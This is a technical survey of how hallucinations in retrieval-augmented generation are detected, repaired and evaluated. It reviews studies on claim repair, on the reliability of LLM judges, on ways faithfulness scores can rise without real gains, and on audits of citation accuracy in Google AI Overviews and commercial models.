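In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026) compared three ways of handling a claim that a check has flagged in a finished draft. They took 916 answers from RAGTruth that a detector had flagged and split them into 7,926 claims. Qwen-2.5-32B compared each claim with the source and flagged 3,014.

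The first option deleted every flagged claim, the second replaced it with the most similar passage from the source, and the third had a language model rewrite it. If a replacement introduced a new number, date or name, or failed a second check, the program rejected it and fell back on the simpler options, ending with deletion. Models from different families, given three other prompts, judged whether each whole answer still contained anything unsupported. The last three columns show how many percentage points the share of answers with unsupported content fell.

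| Repair | Claims kept, per cent | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 62.0 | 39.2 | 26.1 | 4.3 |
| Substitution | 71.6 | 31.7 | 22.3 | 2.8 |
| Rewriting | 79.3 | 28.4 | 20.9 | 1.5 |

All three judges ranked the options in the same order, finding more unsupported material in those that kept more of the answer. Their estimates of the size of the effect differed widely, and none was reliable. The judges flagged errors in between 74 and 98 per cent of the answers that RAGTruth's annotators had marked as free of errors.

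The effect of deletion is clearer from the annotators' own labels, which Mulakkayala and colleagues could match to 6,921 of the claims. The annotators had marked 1,206 of these as at least partly unsupported. The check flagged 1,035 of those, along with 1,549 claims that the annotators had not marked. Deleting every flagged claim would therefore cut the share of unsupported claims from 17.4 to 3.9 per cent, but would also remove 27 per cent of the supported ones.

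If the check flagged only claims it rated as less than 10 per cent likely to be supported, the share of supported claims lost would fall to 19 per cent, and 5.2 per cent of the remaining claims would be unsupported. Some of the apparent false alarms may be real errors that RAGTruth's annotators missed, but the check led to changes in 83.5 per cent of the answers they had marked as error-free.

Rewriting can keep the supported part of a claim. One answer stated that a woman "was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison", but the source supported only the possible prison term. Deletion removed the whole statement, while rewriting kept the prison term. Substitution sometimes lost the original point. For example, it replaced an unsupported claim about a restaurant's ambience with a source sentence complaining about the menu, and the study's measure counted this as a claim kept.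 The study didn't measure which repaired answers readers found most useful.

An older comparison shows the same tension between support and preserving the draft. *RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) compared its own editing system, also called RARR, with EFEC, which was trained on Wikipedia passages. Huang cites figures for both systems, which used the same evidence from web searches to revise passages that a language model had written from memory. EFEC raised the share of supported sentences from 35.4 to 48.3 per cent but rarely preserved the draft's intent. It often condensed a passage into one sentence or dropped the later sentences, and a single sentence is easier to support than several.

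RARR usually preserved the intent but raised the share only to 43.4 per cent. It generates questions about the draft, searches for answers and edits the text only if the evidence contradicts it. When the search finds nothing relevant, RARR tends to leave the claim in place. This is sensible for checking facts on the web, where missing evidence may only mean that the search was poor. With a supplied source, the system should instead remove the claim or mark it as not covered by the document.

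RARR also shows that late repair can correct a fact but leave a conclusion that depended on the error. One draft included the claim that Homer Simpson has five fingers on each hand and therefore needs only one hand to count to five. RARR corrected the number to four but left the conclusion unchanged. A summary can go wrong in the same way if a program corrects "Revenue fell to 2400 million in 2022" but keeps later sentences that explain the fall.

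## Evaluation studies: what the reported gains measure

Reported gains in faithfulness are increases in a score, which can rise for reasons unrelated to whether the model checks its output against the source. How easily this happens depends on who or what judges whether the source supports the output.

### How studies score support

The most direct method is to have people check the answers. RAGTruth, whose labels many of the experiments above rely on, contains 17,790 answers by six models. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGTruth*, gave the models questions with retrieved passages, news articles to summarise, and database records of businesses to describe. Two annotators independently marked each unsupported span and noted whether it conflicted with the source or had no basis in it. They agreed on whether an answer contained an error for 91.8 per cent of answers, but on where the errors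 were for only 78.8 per cent of spans. They also marked additions that might be true but were not in the source, so the labels measure faithfulness to the source rather than factuality.

Human annotation is slow, so many studies use an entailment model instead. ALCE, a benchmark for answers with citations, works this way. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, write $\phi(\text{premise}, s) = 1$ if the model finds that the premise implies statement $s$. Citation recall is the share of statements that follow from all their cited passages taken together. Citation precision is the share of citations that belong to such a statement and are not irrelevant. For a statement with cited passages $C$, a passage $c$ is irrelevant if

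$$\phi(c, s) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \phi(C \setminus \{c\},\, s) = 1$$

Suppose the sentence "Revenue grew by 700 million" cites one passage with the company's 2021 revenue, one with its 2022 revenue and one about its headquarters. The headquarters passage is irrelevant because it doesn't support the claim alone and the other two passages support the claim without it. Neither revenue passage is enough alone, but both count as relevant because removing either one leaves the claim unsupported.

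A third method uses a large language model as the judge. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark in which models answer 1,719 requests about documents of up to 32,000 tokens. It compares seven judge prompts. The one chosen for two of the three judges tells the judge to split the answer into sentences, label each as supported, unsupported, contradictory or not needing support, and give an excerpt as evidence. An answer passes only if every claim that needs support has it. The requests exclude mathematical reasoning, so the benchmark seldom tests claims like "29.2 per cent". According to the survey *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025), newer citation tests have also replaced entailment models with language models, and they check single claims rather than sentences.

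### How often automatic judges agree with people

ALCE's entailment model agreed with people on 85.1 per cent of citation recall judgements and 77.6 per cent of citation precision judgements. Judging a whole answer against a long document is harder, even for much newer models. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a second version of FACTS Grounding that uses GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as judges, and compares their verdicts with human ratings of 320 answers. The judges' published precision and recall imply that people passed 252 answers and failed 68.

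| Judge | Agreement with people, per cent | Supported answers rejected, per cent | Unsupported answers passed, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 72 | 27 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76 | 17 | 51 |
| Passing every answer | 79 | 0 | 100 |

A judge that marked every answer as supported would agree with people more often than either model does. The benchmark's developers therefore chose judges by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported answers. Both models score 65 per cent on this measure, while a judge that marked every answer as supported would score 44.

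These error rates also make real improvements look smaller. Suppose a method raises the true share of supported answers from 70 to 80 per cent. If Gemini's error rates stayed the same, the method's score would rise only from about 74 to 77 per cent. A change in writing style that made supported answers easier to recognise could raise the score by more.

Judges do better on narrower questions. In *FACTUM* (2026), Llama-3.1-70B judged whether sources supported the claims a model had cited them for. *FACTUM* measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On 100 judgements, Llama's kappa with human labels was 0.68, close to the 0.71 between two people.

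Averages can hide disagreement about individual answers. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to rate the groundedness of a student policy assistant's answers from 0 to 2. The model's ratings averaged 1.67 and the human ratings 1.63, but agreement on individual answers was only 0.40 (kappa). Such a judge might estimate the overall score well but still be a poor guide to which answers to keep.

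Some disagreements between models and annotators are the annotators' mistakes. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), adjudicators re-examined summaries on which a GPT or a Gemini model had disagreed with the original labels. In 83 per cent of these cases in one collection and 73 per cent in the other, they sided with whichever had reported an error, the model or the annotators. Measured against the corrected labels, the two models were between 90 and 96 per cent accurate. Those figures are probably somewhat too high, because nobody re-examined the summaries on which the models and the annotators had agreed, so any errors they all missed are still not counted.

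In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), GPT-5 mini matched human labels on 95.3 per cent of 1,853 TruthfulQA answers. TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions, so this high agreement doesn't show how well the model judges factuality for long documents.

### Saying less

Suppose a summary makes ten claims and the source supports eight. A new method drops five claims, including the two unsupported ones. The share of supported claims rises from 80 to 100 per cent, but the reader gets five supported claims instead of eight.

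A program can sometimes remove every error from an answer without being able to find errors. If an answer makes ten claims and two are unsupported, a program that dropped five claims at random would remove both errors 22 per cent of the time (in 56 of the 252 possible selections). The average share of supported claims would stay at 80 per cent, but the score on a test that passes only fully supported answers would rise from 0 to 22 per cent.

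When Wang and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-4B only for support, the share of fully supported answers across their four collections rose from 21 to 41 per cent. Having fewer claims per answer probably explains part of this gain, since the number fell from 16.0 to 11.7. If errors were independent across claims, that drop alone would have raised the share to about 32 per cent, accounting for roughly half of the gain.

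FACTS Grounding tries to prevent this by disqualifying evasive answers. For example, it treats "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" as an evasive answer to a request for the main reasons why revenue fell. In the first version, an answer was disqualified only if all three judges found it evasive. Disqualification lowered scores by 1 to 5 per cent. The filter was probably too lenient, because the published error rates suggest that the judges individually missed 63, 74 and 81 per cent of the evasive answers in a test set. Since all three had to agree, they could together catch at most about 19 per cent.

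### Copying more

Gao and colleagues tested a system that ignores the question and returns the top search result, citing that result as its source. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, this system scored 99.4 per cent on citation recall, compared with 73.6 for ChatGPT. Its output contained 35.1 per cent of the expected short answers, compared with 40.4 for ChatGPT. Returning only the first two sentences of the result scored 98.7 per cent on citation recall but contained 18.9 per cent of the expected answers. Gao and colleagues therefore report citation quality together with correctness and fluency.

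Copying can also raise a score because some judges reject valid paraphrases, as RH-RAG's entailment model did with legal documents. Suppose 80 per cent of a system's answers are supported both before and after a change that makes it copy more. If a judge like Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised 95 per cent of the supported answers after the change instead of 83, the score would rise from 77 to 86 per cent, although the answers were no more faithful.

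### Declining to answer

Huang separates three quantities that a single error rate can confuse. If $A$ means that the system answers and $E$ that the answer contains an error, then

$$\Pr(E \cap A) = \Pr(A)\,\Pr(E \mid A)$$

The share of all requests that get a wrong answer equals coverage (the share that get any answer) multiplied by the error rate among those answers. A system can therefore give fewer wrong answers by answering less often, even if its error rate stays the same.

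An experiment by Niu and colleagues can be used to calculate all three. For each of 450 requests, they had one answer from Llama-2-7B and one from Mistral-7B, and a detector trained on RAGTruth flagged unsupported spans in both. They compared three ways of choosing between the two answers. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published rates.

| Rule | Answers given | Answers with errors, per cent | Answers with errors | Answers without errors |
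|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick one at random | 450 | 52.4 | 236 | 214 |
| Pick the one with fewer flagged spans | 450 | 41.1 | 185 | 265 |
| Answer only if one has no flagged spans | 328 | 19.3 | 63 | 265 |

Choosing the answer with fewer flagged spans produced about 51 more error-free answers. Declining to answer then cut the error rate from 41.1 to 19.3 per cent without adding any more. Nearly all of the 122 withheld answers must have contained errors, so few error-free answers were lost. The lower error rate doesn't show this, because a detector that also withheld a hundred good answers could have reached a similar rate.

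### Using the same judge twice

As the FactCC and RH-RAG results suggested, selecting text with one checker can raise a similar checker's score more than it raises faithfulness. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the best automatic citation recall. On ASQA, this raised citation recall by 8.6 points when measured with the entailment model used for selection, but by only 4.6 points when judged by people. On ELI5, a set of questions that need explanations, the gains were 10.2 and 8.9 points. Citation recall did improve, but the automatic score overstated the gains, by nearly a factor of two on ASQA.

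The link can also come from shared training data, as with LettucePrevent's checker and auditor, or from using a model to judge its own work. Jacovi and colleagues found that models rated their own answers 3.23 per cent higher on average than other models' answers, so they averaged the scores of several judges. The judges also differed in strictness. Their support rates for the same 860 answers by OpenAI's o1-preview were 50, 65 and 69 per cent, so changing the judge between two experiments could look like a large gain.

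### Spending more

Gao and colleagues' selection method needed four drafts per question, and Niu and colleagues' needed two. Context-aware decoding runs the model twice per token. Comparing any of these methods with a single ordinary draft therefore doesn't establish whether a gain comes from the method itself or whether any use of the extra computation would have helped.

The difference can be large. If half of all drafts contain an error and drafts fail independently, at least one of two is error-free 75 per cent of the time, and at least one of four 94 per cent. In practice the gain is smaller, because a difficult source can lead to errors in every draft and the judge may pick the wrong one. Still, a decoding method that doubles the computation ought to beat choosing the better of two ordinary drafts. Huang also asks researchers to report the computation used in preparation, since a steering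 vector that adds almost no computation per token may have needed an extensive search over layers and strengths.

### DoLa and the parts of a score

Combining two measures into one can conceal that they moved in opposite directions. A well-known case is DoLa, which Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, introduced as a way to make models more truthful. It compares layers of one network and consults no source, so its results concern factuality. At each step, the program applies the output layer to the hidden states of several earlier layers as well as the last one. It selects the earlier layer whose prediction differs most from the final prediction and scores each token by

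$$\log \frac{p_{\text{final}}(w)}{p_{\text{early}}(w)}$$

Only tokens at least a tenth as likely as the most likely one are eligible. The idea is that facts emerge in the later layers, so the right token should be the one whose probability rises most in those layers.

The main test was TruthfulQA, where a fine-tuned GPT-3 judged whether each answer was truthful and whether it was informative. "I have no comment" counts as truthful but uninformative. The results for LLaMA-33B are percentages and include scores for an older method that contrasts the model with a smaller one.

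| Decoding | Truthful | Informative | Both | "I have no comment" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.5 | 69.0 | 31.7 | 38.1 |
| DoLa | 56.4 | 92.4 | 49.1 | 8.2 |
| Contrast with a smaller model | 81.5 | 45.0 | 36.7 | 62.7 |

DoLa raised the joint score by 17.4 points, but untruthful answers also rose, from 37.5 to 43.6 per cent of all questions, and the model declined to answer far less often. Ordinary decoding would have been better for someone who mainly wanted to avoid false statements. Contrasting with a smaller model would have been better still, though with that method the model declined to answer most of the questions.

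The gain in the joint score seems to reflect better answers as well as fewer refusals. If every refusal was rated truthful, about 39 per cent of the remaining answers were truthful with ordinary decoding and 53 per cent with DoLa, though the two figures cover different sets of questions. The automatic rater must also have wrongly rated some refusals as informative, because the table's figures for informative answers and refusals with ordinary decoding add up to 107 per cent.

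### What a fair comparison would require

A fair test of a source check would keep the model and the requests the same and change only the check. It would also vary the source, as Huang recommends for contrastive methods. For example, a question might ask for the 2022 revenue stated in a document when the model remembers 3100 million from training.

| Source | Right answer | From memory | Nearest figure in the source | Always declining |
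|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives 3100 for 2022 | 3100 | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Gives 2900 for 2022, wrongly | 2900 | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Gives only 2400 for 2021 | No figure for 2022 | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

None of the three shortcuts works on every source. A study that used only correct documents couldn't distinguish checking from good memory, and adding only wrong documents would still reward copying.

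Comparisons should give each method the same amount of compute, for example by letting ordinary decoding write as many drafts as that amount allows and keep the best. They should also match how much supported content each method keeps. Researchers could run each method at several strengths and compare error rates at settings that preserve the same number of supported claims, or the same share of the points a good answer needs. People who don't know which system wrote which answer should label at least a sample, and any automatic judge should be unrelated to the checker.

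No study described so far meets all of these conditions, but several meet some. Wang and colleagues kept the model, prompts and judges fixed, changed only the training reward, and measured coverage as well as support. Their combined reward raised the share of fully supported answers across the four collections from 21 to 27 per cent. The number of claims also rose, from 16.0 to 24.9, so the gain can't be explained by answers making fewer claims. However, the two models that judged the answers, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-OSS, had also helped to write the lists of points used to measure coverage, and the study didn't include deliberately wrong sources.

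The comparison of RARR and EFEC used the same drafts (150 of each of three kinds) and the same evidence for both editors. It measured how well the edits preserved the drafts' intent, as well as whether the evidence supported the edited text. It is a good test of how much content the editors retain, but it tests repair of a finished text rather than checking during generation.

Among studies of checks during generation, Lee, Park and Lim's study of contrastive decoding comes closest to covering the needed range of sources, because it included ordinary passages, contradicting ones and ones that lacked the answer. Most of the answers were short, so the method could gain little by omitting claims. The method needs three runs per token, so the main missing control is ordinary sampling of three drafts, with a judge to choose among them.

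## Deployed systems: how often answers depart from their sources

Someone studying a product from outside sees only the finished answer and the pages it cites, and can't change the check alone while holding the model and requests fixed, as an experimenter can. The largest study of this kind examined Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), an audit of medical AI Overviews, puts their audience at 2.5 billion people a month.

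### Google's AI Overviews

*Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes at length from Google's November 2026 account of how it produces these summaries. The system first ranks search results and gives the model snippets from them. The model may also run related searches. It writes the response from what it has found, then cites pages that support the response. When choosing which links to show, the system weighs relevance and quality against clear layout and variety of sources.

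Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, entered 55,393 trending US searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and collected 7,583 overviews. They downloaded the cited pages and used a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, to split each overview into single claims. The same model then compared every claim with the full text of the pages its overview cited, producing 98,020 verdicts.

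| Verdict | Meaning | Share of claims, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page states the claim | 84.6 |
| Vague | The pages support it only loosely or by inference | 4.4 |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages conflict | 1.4 |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts the claim | 2.7 |
| Omitted | No cited page addresses the claim | 7.0 |

The last three rows add up to 11.0 per cent, the "one in nine" reported in the news in November, for example in Petrova's (2026) *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*. In one contradicted claim, an overview described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, but according to a page it cited, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. Google has since announced a new model for Search, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, so the figure applies to an earlier version of the product.

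The rate looks worse for whole overviews, which contain 13 claims on average. Only 42 per cent had no unsupported claims, though fewer than 3 per cent had more unsupported claims than supported ones.

Some of the 11 per cent comes from the study's method. Xu and colleagues did not download posts and videos from social platforms, which made up 14 per cent of the references. If these posts and videos supported every unsupported claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to 5.3 per cent. That assumption is too generous, because it counts a claim as supported even when another cited page contradicts it. Counting only the claims that the other cited pages don't mention as supported gives 6.7 per cent.

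A second problem was that weather forecast pages had often changed by the time the crawler reached them, and the pages supported only 48 per cent of claims in the Climate category. Leaving out all Climate overviews would lower the overall rate only to about 10.3 per cent, assuming they were of average length.

The rate may also be too low, because the study counts vague support as support. In one of its examples, the claim was that the 2026 Oscars were scheduled to end at around 10:30 p.m., and the evidence was one page giving that time for the 2025 ceremony and another giving the usual length. A careful reader might accept this as support for an estimate but not for a scheduled time. Counting every claim with vague support as unsupported would raise the rate to 15.4 per cent.

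Two annotators checked 100 of the model's verdicts, 20 of each kind. They agreed with all 60 verdicts of a problem and with 38 of the 40 verdicts of support, and judged the other two too lenient. This suggests that the model read the downloaded text accurately, but the annotators worked from the same text, so their agreement can't show whether a missing video or an earlier version of a forecast supported the claim.

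The 11 per cent measures how often a reader who follows the links will fail to find support for a claim. It is only indirect evidence of how faithful the model was to its input, because the overview model worked from snippets of search results, whereas Xu and colleagues compared its claims with the full text of the linked pages. Suppose a snippet gives a company's 2022 revenue as 3100 million, the model repeats it, and the system links to other pages that don't contain the figure. Xu and colleagues would count this faithful claim as omitted. If the model instead produced the figure from its training and the system then linked to a page that contained it, they would count the claim as clear.

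The sample was also skewed, with just over half the searches about sport and all of them from one location in the United States. Cited pages supported the highest share of claims in health, at 94.8 per cent, but this figure comes from 74 overviews. Xu and colleagues also found that a cited site's credibility was only weakly related to how well it supported the claims. Better search results alone would therefore probably not solve the problem.

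### Invented references and misused ones

A citation can fail because the work doesn't exist, or because it exists but doesn't support the claim. Invented references are easier to expose. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, cites a public tracker's count of 1,598 US court cases involving AI-fabricated citations by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. One court sanctioned attorneys more than $110,000 after they submitted 15 nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations. The tracker counts only discovered cases, so its figures don't show how often models invent references, and the rise may partly reflect wider use and closer scrutiny.

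*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) measured the two failures separately. Its 950 opening questions cover legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second model generates two follow-up questions in the role of the user, and every request includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims. Outside programming, a judge built on GPT-5-mini looks up the reference for each sampled claim, using the full text where possible, and checks whether the work exists as described and whether it supports the claim. In one example of the second failure, a model claimed that SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, covers time-sensitive knowledge. It cited the real SimpleQA paper, but SimpleQA's creators had required answers that don't change over time.

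Web search helped a great deal on average. It reduced the rate of failures from 60.0 to 30.2 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5, and from 53.8 to 38.2 per cent for GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched on. (These averages mix two units, since the benchmark scores programming by the answer and everything else by the claim.)

Fan and colleagues also published the rate of reference failures for the research questions. Subtracting this rate from the total gives the share of claims that cited a real work that didn't support them.

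| Model | Web search | Reference missing or wrong, per cent | Real reference, unsupported claim, per cent | Total, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | No | 28.1 | 47.2 | 75.3 |
| | Yes | 6.4 | 46.2 | 52.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 38.6 | 45.4 | 84.0 |
| | Yes | 7.0 | 22.6 | 29.6 |

GPT-5.2 improved almost entirely by citing works that exist. The share of its claims that misused a real work hardly changed, even though it cited more real works. Among claims with a sound reference, its failure rate fell from 66 to 49 per cent. Claude both cited works that exist more often and misused real works in a smaller share of claims. Its failure rate among claims with a sound reference fell from 74 to 24 per cent.

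Some of these claims may depart from their sources because the model never had the full text. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results, so a model may have seen only a title and a snippet and filled in the rest from memory. Fan and colleagues suggest that the gap between the two models arises partly from what they retrieved, since Claude cited more encyclopedic pages and GPT-5.2 more research papers. A check against the source would have caught these claims only if the system had first obtained the source.

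Search did not reduce failures in every domain. With search, GPT-5.2's failure rate on legal questions rose from 33.5 to 35.6 per cent, and Claude's on programming rose from 25.7 to 29.0 per cent.

Between 3 and 20 per cent of the incorrect references in a first answer also reappeared in later answers. In the three subjects that required citations, the failure rate rose as the conversation went on. The case for early checking predicts this effect, which appeared here in long answers by commercial models. In programming the rate fell, probably because the follow-up questions became narrower.

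The judge agreed with human annotators on 97.0 per cent of references but only 87.9 per cent of decisions about content, compared with 92.5 per cent between the two annotators. That comparison covered ten answers containing just over 120 claims. An error rate of about one in eight is small compared with the difference between 46 and 23 per cent, but it could explain some of the smaller differences between models. The questions are deliberately hard, so the totals are not a guide to everyday use.

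### Scores when the document is supplied

Tests that supply the document remove the search component. FACTS Grounding does this, and its developers have combined it with tests of answers from memory and answers with web search. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives these percentages:

| Model | Supplied document | Memory only | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|
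| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 55.8 | 77.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76.4 | 83.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 30.6 | 73.2 |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did equally well when answering from a document, although their scores were 21 points apart when they answered from memory, so knowing more evidently doesn't make a model more faithful to a text.

The first column counts whole answers, and a single unsupported claim fails an answer, so its scores are not comparable with the 89 per cent of claims that Xu and colleagues found supported. By that stricter standard, AI Overviews scored 42 per cent. The FACTS scores are also lower because the automatic judges rejected some answers that people had accepted. At that rate of rejection, even a model that never departed from its document would score only about 78 per cent, so the best scores are closer to the maximum than they appear.

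Summarisation leaderboards measure how often a model's summary adds something that isn't in the document. CodingFleet, which sells access to many models, reports a rate of 12.0 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 on the leaderboard run by Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software. The same model ranked second on the overall index of AA-Omniscience, which tests models on factual questions without supplying a source, so here too doing well from memory did not go with doing well on a document.

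The newest figures often come from tests of memory, so they are easy to misread. Voss reports that Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 4.2 per cent on AA-Omniscience in November 2026, the lowest of any model that answered at least 45 per cent of the questions correctly. This is good evidence that the model seldom makes up an answer when it lacks the correct one, but it doesn't show how often the model would add a cause for the growth in revenue when summarising a report that gives none. The source-based scores above are for older models. Google, for example, has since moved from Gemini 3 to Gemini 4, so current rates may well be lower.

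### What citation features guarantee

Companies use the words "grounding" and "citation" for methods that offer quite different levels of assurance. The weakest is an instruction to cite sources. In HalluHard, models that had this instruction but no search tool gave a missing or wrong reference for 28 to 39 per cent of their claims about research. With search, they still did so for 6 or 7 per cent.

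A program can do better by building the link itself. If it takes the address from a search index, the page must have existed when the index recorded it. Links in AI Overviews can also carry a text fragment, a short string from the page that tells the browser which passage to highlight. Like a mask on quotations, this nearly guarantees that a cited passage exists, although the page may change later. Neither method guarantees that the passage supports the sentence beside it.

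Determining whether a passage supports a claim requires comparing the two. Google's *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features* covers how the company checks that responses and links are accurate, and according to Schwartz, these checks happen before the response appears on screen. They can remove a claim or withhold the whole overview, but checking a completed draft can't stop an early error from affecting the sentences after it.

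Google has described the result in different ways. In a post about early mistakes in AI Overviews, Google (2024) wrote that they generally don't "hallucinate" as other products might, and attributed most errors to misread queries, misread nuances on web pages or a lack of good information. The contradicted claims that Xu and colleagues found could fit that account, but the omitted ones fit it less well, even after allowing for the pages the study couldn't read. In a help page, *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, Google says more bluntly that the overviews "can and will make mistakes" and that users should click the links to check important information. Overviews have a median of eight references, so checking them is a fair amount of work for someone who wants a quick answer.

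### From experiments to products

Limited access is the first obstacle for anyone building on another company's model. Commercial APIs often return only text or the probabilities of the few most likely tokens, which rules out contrastive decoding, probes and steering. Providers have full access to their own models, so this obstacle can't explain why a provider would leave these methods out of its own products.

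Anyone running a deployed system has to consider cost and delay. Most contrastive methods and token-level checkers slow generation, whereas checking the finished answer can take a single pass over the source. A search company that must return answers almost immediately therefore has a clear reason to prefer the latter.

Many products also display text as the model writes it. A method that backtracks would have to either delete words the user has already read or hold each sentence back until it passes the check. Holding back one sentence at a time would be tolerable in a long report but less so in a short reply, where the first sentence is most of the answer.

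Constrained decoding is the technique from these experiments that has clearly reached commercial use, but commercial systems use it to enforce format. It can ensure that a revenue field holds a whole number, but not that the number is right. A grammar is the same for every request, whereas checking whether a source supports the output involves a new document each time and a checker that makes mistakes.

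Damage to good answers also matters more in a product than in an experiment. The source and the model's memory probably agree on most requests, so a provider that used context-aware decoding for everyone would risk spoiling many good answers to fix a few bad ones, unless it could tell in advance which requests needed the method.

It is hard for outsiders to tell which of these methods a product already uses, because providers rarely disclose what runs during generation and none of the studies above could switch a component off. If an overview gives revenue of 2400 million for 2022, the search may have returned an outdated page, the model may have misread a good one, or the system may have attached the wrong link to a correct reading of another page. A check may have missed the error, or no check may have run. Only the provider can settle the question, by repeating the same requests with the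 check on and off and recording exactly what text the model received.
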